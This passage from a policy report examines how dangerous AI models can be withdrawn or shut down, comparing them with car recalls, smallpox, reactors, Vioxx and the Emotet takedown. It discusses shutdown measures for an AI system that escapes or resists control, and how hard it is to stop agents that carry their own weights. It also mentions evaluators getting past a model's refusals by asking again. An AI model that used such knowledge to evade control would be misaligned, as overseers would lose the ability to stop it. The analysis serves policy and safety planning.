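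Cloud companies are a better point of control for the largest models, because running one takes several expensive GPUs, which most people would rather rent. A company that runs the model for customers can switch it off as quickly as a developer can, and it knows who its customers are. But the developer can't make this choice for the host, as OctoAI showed when it kept offering WizardLM-2. The developer would also have to find every host, and some are in countries where neither the developer nor its government has any influence.

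Licences restrain people who worry about being sued. Meta could demand the removal of LLaMA because it had never given the public permission to copy the model. A developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence has less legal basis for such a demand. Apache 2.0, a common licence that LAION used for its cleaned dataset, is irrevocable by its own terms as long as users follow them. Even restrictive terms do little once a file has spread. *An Ethical Highlighter* notes that creators who allow only non-commercial use can't enforce that limit after third parties have the data.

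Authorities have also ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, delete facial-recognition models it had developed using its customers' photos. An order like that can work if the company has the only copies. If Everalbum had published the weights, the same order would have removed only the company's own copy.

Copyright law could conceivably reach further. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that some models have memorised some books. Some authors suing AI companies argue that such a model is itself an unlawful copy or adaptation of their work, though courts have so far been unreceptive. If a court agreed, each download of the model might be unlawful too, and the paper conservatively assumes a million downloads of one model. Reputable companies would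 presumably stop using it. But the paper expects the main effect to be a crushing financial liability for the developer, which wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

The time gained by a partial removal therefore depends on whom it is meant to stop. People who wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost a day at most, and people who wanted WizardLM-2 may not have lost any time. Removal could reduce casual use for years, although the only evidence of a decline is the drop in GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M. A withdrawal meant to prevent a catastrophe has to stop people who are determined to get the model.

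### Protecting the weights and deciding whether to release them

If copies cannot be recovered, a developer has to prevent the copying, by not publishing a dangerous model's weights and by guarding them against theft. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) finds no technological obstacle to limiting open release or to giving a restricted set of users controlled access. It rates the readiness of security against theft as medium, meaning that it still needs significant work. It gives its lowest rating to two ideas that might make a stolen copy less useful, models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain. The most reliable protection at present is therefore a developer's decision not to publish the weights, and publishing them cannot be undone.

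Staged release lets the developer delay that decision. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends staged release, controlled access, and a decision before each major stage on whether to proceed. Heron's maker could host the model for six months, watch how people misuse it, and take the one irreversible step, publishing the weights, only if it found nothing alarming.

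Controlled access has to mean access to a hosted model, though. Meta also restricted LLaMA to approved people, but it gave them the weights, which leaked a week later. Approving recipients is a much weaker protection than keeping the weights, because a single careless or ill-intentioned recipient can leak them.

The main objection to keeping weights private is that outsiders can't inspect the model or build on it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* describes the many derivatives on public repositories as a measure of how much innovation open release makes possible. Keeping weights private also achieves less if another developer has published a comparable model. These are good reasons to publish most models, but they are weaker for a model that could help somebody attack a water supply. By publishing it, the developer would be betting that it had already found every dangerous ability,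 and O'Brien and colleagues' handbook describes how users find new ones after release.

### Stopping a system on someone else's machines

A dangerous system might be running on machines that its developer can't reach. A criminal group might be using a stolen model for a large cyberattack, or an agent might be operating outside anyone's control. The system still needs processors, a network connection and electricity that other people control.

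In an appendix on emergency shutdown, Barnett and colleagues write that the authorities would first have to find the hardware running the copies, for example through the system's network address. They consider a shutdown relatively straightforward if the system runs only in data centres, but are unsure it is technically possible if the system has spread across large numbers of personal computers.

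*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of response for an AI system that has escaped human control. The mildest affects at most one facility and could be carried out by the developer or the building's operator. The second includes shutting down clusters of processors or whole regions of a cloud service, cutting parts of the network, and disabling robots. The most severe shuts down electricity supply and industrial production. Each step up would require approval from a higher level of government.

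Cutting off a data centre is the most practical of these measures. Its owner could do so voluntarily or on a government's order, if someone has identified the right one. But taking down a cloud region to stop one customer would also stop any hospital, bank or shop whose systems ran there.

Network isolation leaves the machines running but cuts them off from the rest of the world. Network operators would have to do this, and Gruetzemacher suggests that governments prepare to split national networks into segments. Quoting earlier work by Vermeer at RAND, he regards a complete shutdown of the global network as particularly difficult. A partial shutdown could disrupt an AI system without stopping its spread, and would still interrupt ordinary communication and commerce. He warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply chain catastrophe.

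Governments and cloud companies could also deny a system the computing power to grow. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks on customers who rent processors, and tracking where AI chips go. These measures are less destructive than a shutdown, and some would be useful before any emergency. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would reduce legitimate customers' privacy and greatly increase government power. They rate chip tracking as ready now but controls on consumer hardware as far from ready, so this approach also works best against large installations.

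The last resort is to cut off electricity. Barnett and colleagues list shutting down parts of the grid as a research topic, along with weapons that disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse. Gruetzemacher expects a shutdown of this kind to harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He would reserve it for the imminent loss of human control over the future, and would require approval at the highest political level and extremely confident proof. He concedes that such proof may be unlikely to come quickly, which is a serious problem for an emergency measure.

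Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading during a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor, for accidents in which several AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene. Operators can reset the breakers easily, so a false alarm does little harm, and he thinks companies and regulators could introduce them now. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. If a system resists control, he would keep each restriction in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it early would bring the danger back. He also recommends investing in backup supplies of food, medicines and power, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect people to survive it.

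Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies in general. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But the shutdown measures are only proposals. Gruetzemacher does not address how anyone would detect a runaway system or confirm what it is, and his middle category of measures depends on the system running on infrastructure that the authorities can reach and control.

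The measures could plausibly stop a system that needs thousands of processors, because few buildings contain that many. They are useless against one person running a stolen copy of Heron on a few GPUs at home, because no government would black out a city to stop him. The sensible response is for the police to find him and take his computer, which they can do only if they know about him. Barnett and colleagues warn that controlling dangerous AI after its release will take much more invasive measures than controlling it beforehand, and may be impossible. They want governments to start tracking AI chips internationally soon, since every year of delay leaves more chips to find.

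## How do model weights differ from physical hazards?

Police seizing a computer with stolen weights on it are doing much the same job as a regulator taking a faulty car or a harmful medicine off the market. Both have to find a physical object and deal with it where it is. Regulators have done this for decades and have sometimes measured how often it works.

Six properties determine how hard it is to shut down or withdraw something dangerous: how much another copy costs to make, whether anyone can find all the copies, whether one switch stops them all, how much danger remains after the shutdown, whether people can undo the shutdown, and how many people depend on what is being shut down. A hosted model and one whose weights have been copied differ on almost all of these, so a comparison with a physical hazard that fits one usually misleads about the other.

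### Recalls of cars and household products

Conditions for recalling cars are unusually good. Cars have identification numbers and registered owners, the repair is free, and US law requires the manufacturer to write to owners within 60 days of reporting a defect. Even so, many cars are never fixed. According to the *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, major manufacturers had repaired 61% of the vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022 by the fifth quarter of each recall. The yearly rate ranged from 52% to 69%. These figures leave out cars that the manufacturers reported as exported, stolen or scrapped, though exported cars may still be on the road in another country.

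Age makes a large difference. When the oldest car in a recall was no more than three years old, owners brought in 84% of the cars. The regulator's table lists 34% for four to nine years and 63% for ten years or more, which contradicts the regulator's finding that completion falls with age. The last two figures may be swapped.

Recalls also reached more cars when the repair was ready sooner, with about 80% of cars fixed when it was ready within 60 days and about 50% when owners had to wait a year. Delay may not explain the whole gap, because some of the slowest recalls also involved very old cars. The largest of these were for Takata air bags, which could burst and throw metal at drivers and passengers. Mercedes-Benz had fixed 12% of its Takata cars by the fifth quarter, compared with 70% in its other recalls.

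These owners were the people the air bags would have injured, and most still hadn't had them replaced. Recall rates are therefore probably an optimistic guide to how many people would delete a downloaded model if its developer asked them to. Someone who keeps a copy of Heron, the invented model that attacks water utilities, isn't in danger from it and may be keeping it because it is dangerous.

The figures for household products are much lower. Carol Cave, an official at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), presented an analysis of 865 closed cases at a 2018 workshop (CPSC, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts*, 2018). Companies had refunded, repaired or replaced about 65% of the products overall, including those still in warehouses and shops, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had. The consumer rate rose with price, from 4% for products under $20 to about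 32% for those costing $10,000 or more.

Many of the missing products were probably harmless by then. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit for Congress, warns that the correction rate can mislead because people may throw a cheap product away when they hear of the recall. Cave made a similar point about people who keep a product but use it more carefully. For children's products, Kids In Danger's *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed* (2024) gives a higher figure, 22% of those in consumers' hands. That figure is rough because the campaign group asked for records of 96 recalls from 2022 and only 34 had enough data to use, according to its *Recall Reality* (2024).

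The gap between 65% and 6% is the most useful figure here for AI. Companies can reach the products in their own warehouses, though not all of them, because goods get stolen or the inventory is out of date. Once a product is in someone's home, the company depends on that person to read a notice and act on it. A hosted model is like a product still in the warehouse, because its developer can cut off every customer without their help. Published weights are like products already in people's homes, except that anyone who has them can make more copies.

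Recall rates are also misleading when applied to model weights. A manufacturer that replaces 61% of its faulty air bags prevents roughly 61% of the injuries, because each air bag endangers only the people in one car. But if Heron's maker somehow deleted 99% of the downloaded copies of its weights, one saboteur with a remaining copy could still attack as many water utilities as before. The proportion deleted matters for casual misuse but very little for a planned attack.

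The CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) found that recalls work best when the company contacts buyers directly, which it can do only if it knows who they are. A developer that gives out weights by application has a list of recipients to contact, which a developer that posts them on a public website generally lacks.

### The smallpox virus

A virus resembles copied weights more than a car does, because anyone with a sample can grow more. Smallpox is also the closest anyone has come to withdrawing something dangerous from the entire world.

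Vaccination ended natural transmission of smallpox in 1977. The following year, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of the disease after the virus probably escaped from a laboratory in her building. Under pressure from the World Health Organization, laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over until only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and a Russian institute at Koltsovo in Siberia officially held the virus.

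This worked partly because few laboratories had the virus to begin with, and those that did had little reason to keep it. Growing smallpox takes live cells, trained staff and a laboratory that can contain the virus, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them to a hard drive.

Even with these advantages, the search missed some smallpox. In 2014, staff clearing out a cold room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found vials of the virus that had apparently been there since the 1950s. People had forgotten the vials rather than hidden them, and tests found live virus in two.

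The two official stocks of smallpox virus still exist. The World Health Organization's member states agreed decades ago that the stocks should eventually be destroyed, but have kept postponing the date, mainly so that scientists can finish work on vaccines and treatments. Destruction would be irreversible, which is also a reason developers give for keeping old model weights.

Destroying the last vials of smallpox virus may no longer eliminate it for good. Scientists have published the virus's genetic sequence, and in 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA they had ordered by mail. A skilled team could presumably do the same with smallpox. To that extent the virus is like a published model, which would still exist in other people's copies if the developer deleted its own.

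Yet the comparison exaggerates the danger of storing AI weights carelessly. Smallpox spreads from person to person, so an accidentally broken vial could infect one laboratory worker and start an epidemic. A forgotten copy of Heron could sit on an old hard drive for years and do nothing until somebody loaded it and gave it a task.

### What remains after the stop

Nuclear reactors do have a central switch. Operators, or an automatic system, drop control rods into the core, where they absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds. But radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat, at first about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full output. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, this is roughly 200 megawatts, and a day later it is still more than 10 megawatts. Somebody has to keep pumping water through the core to carry the heat away.

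At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, the three reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the generators that powered the cooling systems. All three cores melted over the next few days.

A model has no equivalent of this heat. When the processors stop, the weights are an inert file, so in this respect a hosted chat model is far safer to switch off than a reactor.

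After an AI model is shut down, the things it produced while running remain, such as attack code that users saved or programs that an agent planted on other people's computers. Reactor engineers know where the leftover heat is and calculated how much there would be before they built the plant, but an agent's operator may have to reconstruct what it did from logs, which could be incomplete. Reactors are a useful example for planning an AI shutdown because their operators treat shutdown as the start of a procedure, but they are a poor guide to the remaining danger, which for AI can be much smaller or much harder to find.

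After a medicine is withdrawn, the doses already sold mostly get used up, whereas model weights are not used up by running them. On September 30, 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx worldwide, after a trial found that patients who took it for more than 18 months had about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo. About two million people were taking it at the time. They still had tablets at home, but these ran out, and pharmacies had no more.

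Withdrawing Vioxx also served its patients' interests, since hardly anyone wants a painkiller that can cause heart attacks, and they could switch to another drug. Switching probably made them safer, but a saboteur who finds a replacement for Heron can carry on. Vioxx is therefore a good comparison for a model that gives its users bad advice, like the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled back, but not for one that helps people attack others.

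The withdrawal could at least be undone. In 2005 a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) narrowly voted that Vioxx could return to sale, though it never did. Bringing a medicine back requires new factory runs, new packaging and doctors willing to prescribe it, whereas Fable 5 came back the day after the government lifted its order.

### Software inside medical devices and cars

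Some physical products already contain AI, so we can check whether software makes them easier to recall. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched the FDA's recall records in November 2024 for 950 AI-enabled devices the agency had cleared. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, in 182 separate events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. Of the 182, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

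When the study ended, 108 of the 182 software recalls (59%) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Some of those devices may already have been fixed, because the FDA counts corrections as well as removals as recalls, and the paperwork can continue after the repair is done. The study also excluded software updates that companies hadn't labelled as recalls, so it probably missed many of the quickest fixes.

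*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 14 of 664 software-only devices (2.1%) and 29 of 239 devices that combine software with hardware (12.1%). Hardware gives a device more ways to fail, so the higher recall rate doesn't show that the AI in the combined devices was worse. The median recall came 458 days after authorisation. Switching software off takes very little of that time, and most of it presumably passed with the device in use before anybody noticed a problem.

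Dangerous machines are easier to withdraw when the company responsible for them also operates them. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and two days later the company paused its driverless service across the United States. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise ran the cars itself, so it didn't have to persuade hundreds of owners to bring them in for a fix, which makes its fleet about as close as a physical hazard gets to a hosted model.

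The accident also shows that stopping can be dangerous. The car dragged the woman because its software was trying to pull over, which is usually the safe thing to do after a collision. A chat model can stop mid-sentence without hurting anyone, but an AI system that is driving a car or controlling the pumps at a water utility needs a safe way to stop, and the software that does this can also fail.

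Manufacturers can also send new software to cars that other people own. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add safeguards to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and sent the update over the air. A few months later, after updated cars had crashed, the regulator began investigating whether the fix was good enough. Like Tesla, a developer that adds a classifier to a hosted model can reach every user almost at once but still has to find out whether the new safeguard works.

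All of these updates rely on the product accepting instructions from its maker. Downloaded weights don't receive instructions from their developer, so Tesla's update is a misleading comparison for an open-weight model.

### The Emotet takedown

Emotet was malware that spread mainly through spam email and let its operators install other malicious programs on the computers it infected. Like copied weights, it was on a huge number of machines that the people trying to stop it didn't control, but it could receive remote instructions, which weights can't.

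In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the infrastructure of the Emotet malware, as Eurojust announced in *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers, according to the US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

*Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Newman, 2021), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes how the operation worked. Roughly every fifteen minutes, an infected computer tried to contact a list of servers, which passed its messages to other servers that the criminals rented. Police got into some of the rented servers and replaced the malware there with their own file. Infected computers downloaded this file as if it were a normal update. It changed the encryption keys and the list of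 servers, so the computers contacted the police instead and the criminals could no longer reach them.

It was slower than this suggests because a computer had to be on and connected to get the file. More than 45,000 infected computers appeared to be in the United States, but only about 2,000 there had received the file by February 19, more than three weeks after it became available. Newman asked the court for another two weeks.

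The police later used the same channel to remove the malware. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reported that the file was set to uninstall Emotet from each computer at 1 pm on April 25, by that computer's clock. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* put the number of machines at roughly a million. The operation didn't remove other malware that Emotet had already installed, such as programs that stole passwords.

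Emotet returned in November 2021, almost ten months after the takedown, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. The criminals used another network of infected computers to spread it. By March 2022 it was on about 130,000 machines in 179 countries (The Hacker News, 2022), about 8% of the number investigators had identified before the takedown. The police had cleaned the victims' computers, but somebody still had the program and knew how to use it.

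The Emotet takedown shows that police can remove software from a million computers they don't own and delay its return by most of a year. But this worked only because Emotet regularly contacted a server for instructions, and police could take over that server. A copy of Heron's weights doesn't contact any server, so police couldn't remove it this way.

If an AI agent that spread from computer to computer relied on a hosted model, the model's developer could stop it by blocking its account, probably faster than the police stopped the Emotet malware. If the agent carried its own weights, nobody could block it that way, but it would need hardware that could run them. Emotet was small enough to hide on a school's office computers, while a leading open-weight model would need several GPUs, whose owner would probably notice. Smaller models don't need that much hardware, so this limit protects people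 only from the most capable ones.

### Comparing the six properties

| Property | Hosted model | Copied weights | Physical hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Outsiders have no file to copy | Almost nothing | A car needs a factory, a virus needs a laboratory |
| Finding every copy | Usually possible for the developer and its cloud partners | Impossible once copies have spread | 61% of recalled cars repaired; about 6% of household products in consumers' hands |
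| Central switch | Yes | No | Reactors and company-run fleets have one; medicines and privately owned products mostly don't |
| Danger after the stop | What users saved and what agents have already done | The model keeps running | A reactor's heat, leftover tablets |
| Undoing the stop | Easy while the developer keeps the weights | Nobody can undo the release | Slow for medicines, easier for cars, very hard for a destroyed virus |
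| People who depend on it | Possibly hundreds of millions, who all lose it together | Existing users keep their copies | Varies widely; owners usually respond to a recall over months |

A hosted model is easier to remove than almost any physical hazard, mainly because its developer doesn't have to track down copies or persuade users to give them up. Only a fleet like Cruise's comes close, and Cruise still had to take its cars off the road. The advantage disappears if someone steals the weights. Car manufacturers don't face this risk, because stealing a faulty car doesn't give the thief the means to make more.

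Copied weights are harder to remove than cars, medicines or even laboratory stocks of the smallpox virus. The virus is much worse if it gets out, because it spreads without anyone's help, but governments have reduced the known stocks to two laboratories. Nobody has a realistic way to do that with a model that people have downloaded a million times.

A hosted model can be worse than most physical products on only one property, the number of people who depend on it. Car owners respond to a recall over months, and nearly all of them keep driving in the meantime. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers lost the model within hours, whether or not they had a replacement. Central control makes a hosted model easy to switch off, but it also means that everyone who relies on the model loses it at once.

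## What does a sudden withdrawal prevent, and what does it cost?

When Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5, so did anyone who was using it to break into computer networks. How much this protected the public depends on what the attackers could use instead, and how much it hurt other users depends on what they could use instead. Often both groups can switch to the same model.

### Harm that moves to another model

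A withdrawal prevents only the harm that people can't do with a substitute. Suppose ten attackers would each have used Heron to attack a water utility over three months, costing a town $1 million each time. The company suspends Heron on the first day. Four attackers give up, and the other six switch to a rival's model and succeed anyway. Because 60% of the harm has moved to a substitute, the suspension prevents $4 million of damage instead of $10 million. In general, the harm prevented is the harm expected without the withdrawal, multiplied by one minus the share that moves to substitutes. Heron's honest customers lose the same amount whatever that share is.

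The share has to be measured by the damage that moves to the rival's model, not by the number of attackers who switch. If that model is less capable and only three of the six attacks succeed, 30% of the harm has moved and the suspension prevents $7 million.

In principle, withdrawing Heron could lead to more harm than it prevents. Heron's developer can read what its customers ask, ban their accounts and warn the police. It can't see what an attacker does with a downloaded model on his own computer, so attacks by people who switch to one may be harder to stop than those Heron would have helped with.

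Much of the June dispute was about this share. Anthropic's test of eight other models suggested that it was close to 100%, while officials thought nothing could replace Mythos for harder attacks. Both could be right, because a model can be easy to replace for some tasks but not others.

The quickest substitute for a withdrawn model is usually another company's hosted model. In May 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all scored between 155 and 160 on an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests. That difference is small, since each score could be off by several points. An attacker could switch between these models in an afternoon. But a rival's model is only a substitute if its safeguards fail too, and its developer can also withdraw it. Open-weight models are the more lasting problem because nobody can withdraw them.

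### How many months a withdrawal buys

Epoch AI estimated in the same month that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. That gap is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made more specific measurements for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The first test was a set of 70 separate hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that take an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

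In the second, harder test, each model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network by itself, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI puts the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives the newest and slightly larger figure, a lag of six to seven months on hacking as of October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3. The gap may have widened over the summer, but these figures don't show that it did, because the two organisations used different tests. AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

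These estimates could be wrong in either direction. AISI didn't try especially hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be shorter. But *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers can't train for, and concluded that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests suggest. That would lengthen Epoch AI's estimate from four months to seven or eight. The post also notes that this correction may be too large, because some companies that host open-weight models run them badly, which makes the models look weaker in tests than they are.

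Three to eight months therefore seems a fair range for hacking. AISI says its results don't carry over to other abilities, so the range may not apply to help with biological weapons.

A withdrawal almost never protects the public for the whole lag between a closed model and an open-weight model that matches it, because the lag begins when the closed model is released. Suppose an open-weight model will match Heron six months after Heron's launch. Withdrawing Heron after three weeks would protect the public for a little over five months, but only for one month if the company took five months to discover the danger. Fable 5 was an unusually good case because Anthropic withdrew it three days after release. If the six-to-seven-month lag held, an open-weight model with the same hacking ability would appear around the end of 2026, so even a permanent withdrawal would have protected the public for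 only about half a year.

Switching models is also cheap. AISI estimated that a long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Withdrawing a closed model is already too late to do much about some attacks, because anyone can now prepare them with downloaded weights. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working attacks on the browser. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

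Restricting closed models may still keep some hacking capability from malicious users, though some people conclude that it is pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a newsletter written two weeks after the Fable 5 order, reads a joint warning from the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI hacking tools from malicious users. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, and still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. It also ranked GLM-5.2 below Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout the suspension.

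"Moot" was too strong in June. The best closed model was ahead of the best open-weight one, and withdrawing it could have kept some attackers from having that extra ability for some months. The value of that delay depends on how defenders use it. AISI calls the gap a preparation time, in which people with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. If nobody fixes the weaknesses, a withdrawal only delays the attacks by half a year.

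### What remains after the system is gone

Some harm continues after a withdrawal even if nobody switches to a substitute. The best-studied case is an algorithm that British exam boards used for a few days in August 2020. The pandemic had cancelled A-levels, the school-leaving exams that decide university places, which students take in more than 160 countries. Teachers sent in an estimated grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject, and the algorithm adjusted the grades using each school's results in earlier years. Students around the world protested when the boards released the grades on August 11. Within a week, the boards dropped the algorithm and reissued grades based on the teachers' estimates.

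Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Imprint*, interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh. They found that dropping the algorithm didn't remove its effects, because schools had made their estimates for it. Many Bangladeshi schools kept no rigorous records, since students traditionally do most of their work in the last two months before the exam. The schools hurriedly improvised data, often from online mock exams, and some students copied from the published answers. Teachers also marked harshly, as they usually do to make students work harder, and many assumed that the algorithm would raise the grades to compensate. When the boards withdrew the algorithm, these improvised and deliberately low marks remained.

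One teacher had 83 missed calls in two hours on results day, many from students who blamed the teacher for their grades. All this evidence comes from one country and from people recalling events a year or more later, although some shared emails that supported their accounts.

The exam algorithm was unusual because somebody went back and changed its decisions. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of algorithms that organisations abandoned or faced calls to abandon, found that most owners never revisited past decisions. Employers didn't look again at CVs that a hiring algorithm had rejected, and officials didn't reopen child-welfare cases that an algorithm had led them to close. Compensation was rare and uneven. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had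 cut, and nothing to hundreds of others in the same position.

The same study describes a product that outlasted its withdrawal. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen, and a month later the company renamed itself Geolitica. Dozens of American cities had contracts with the company, many of them undisclosed. Another police-technology company later bought Geolitica's intellectual property and still maintains versions of the software.

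These were single-purpose scoring systems, very different from a general model like Heron, but the lesson about counting harm applies to both. A developer or government that counts only future harm will think the job is finished on the day of the withdrawal, when the work of finding and repairing the harm already done may be just starting.

### Businesses and public services

A sudden withdrawal also cuts off everyone who was using the system for something harmless. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, says businesses in Europe and Asia lost their AI infrastructure for 19 days with no recourse. That overstates it a little, since they lost one model and could still use Anthropic's others. McCann doesn't estimate what it cost them.

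The June suspension probably cost customers little, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Few companies could have built much on the model in that time, and most presumably went back to whatever they had used the week before. The same 19 days could have cost far more if the government had ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model that customers had relied on for a year, with their software tuned to its behavior and no recent alternative in place.

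*The Fall of an Algorithm* found that chatbots and other stand-alone products were much easier to abandon than systems that other work depended on. Its examples of systems that were hard to abandon come mostly from government. When American courts ruled against algorithms that decided how much home care disabled people should get, officials had to scramble to create a new process, for example by training human assessors, while people still needed care.

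The US government has also had to estimate how much it depended on a model. In February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Defense Department and some other agencies had up to six months to phase the products out. A federal judge temporarily blocked the measures the following month, so the episode is little evidence of what agencies would have lost by leaving, but it does show how long officials thought they needed to replace a supplier they had just called a security risk. Four months later, the government gave Fable 5's customers no notice.

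The comparison isn't quite fair, because in February the government was punishing a supplier, while in June it believed it was facing an urgent danger. But a hospital or benefits office that takes six months to move off a model in good conditions would not manage it in an evening, even if the model became dangerous.

The developer also loses money. When Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, the drug had brought in about $2.5 billion the year before, and the company's shares fell by more than a quarter on the day of the announcement. An AI developer with several models on sale loses less, because customers who switch to an older model still pay it. Much of the developer's loss is not a loss to the public, because customers spend the money with a competitor instead. The loss matters mainly because it gives the developer a reason to wait for more evidence before withdrawing a model.

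### Defenders who lose a tool

Withdrawing a model could itself cause harm by taking it from the people who protect computer systems. The June order took Mythos 5 from the defenders who were using it, and some American organisations got it back after two weeks. Many organisations take much longer than that to fix a known flaw, so the effect was probably small. A long withdrawal would undermine its own purpose, because the extra months are useful only if defenders spend them finding weaknesses, and the withdrawn model may be their best tool for that.

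Attackers are also less likely than defenders to obey a withdrawal order. A bank's security team will stop using a model on the day the law requires it, while a criminal who has stolen the weights will keep using it.

Defenders can avoid this by using a model that nobody can take away. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks Delangue is overstating this and that companies shouldn't publish models with dangerous abilities, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

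Each of them has a point about a different kind of defender. Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and processors to run a large model during an emergency. Most hospitals have neither. They depend on security firms and software suppliers, and a few months of warning before attackers get a new ability helps them more than a model they could download. Those firms and suppliers need the strongest model available, which is an argument for letting trusted defenders keep access when everyone else loses it.

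### People attached to a model

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. It was offering what it considered a better model, and there was no safety emergency. Many users were distraught. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected Japanese and English comments from just after the switch, including one from a Japanese user who wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning." OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026 it announced that it would retire the model in February, and users protested again, under the hashtag #keep4o.

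It is hard to say how many of the protesters were grieving. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) coded 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in 402 of them, or 27%. Other posts came from people who had built GPT-4o into the way they wrote or did business and found GPT-5 less dependable. Paying customers also objected to losing the right to choose their own tools. Only 93 posts expressed both attachment to the model and dependence on it for work.

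*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified a much larger set of about 57,000 posts and also found a mixture of topics. Of these posts, 30% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. Nearly 10% were about users' rights and how much power a company should have to change a model. Others complained about the notice period, the pace of the retirement and whether the replacement was ready.

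People who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users, so these shares don't apply to ChatGPT's users in general. But ChatGPT has so many users that if even a small fraction reacted this way, many people would be distressed, including some who had been using the model as a substitute for a therapist.

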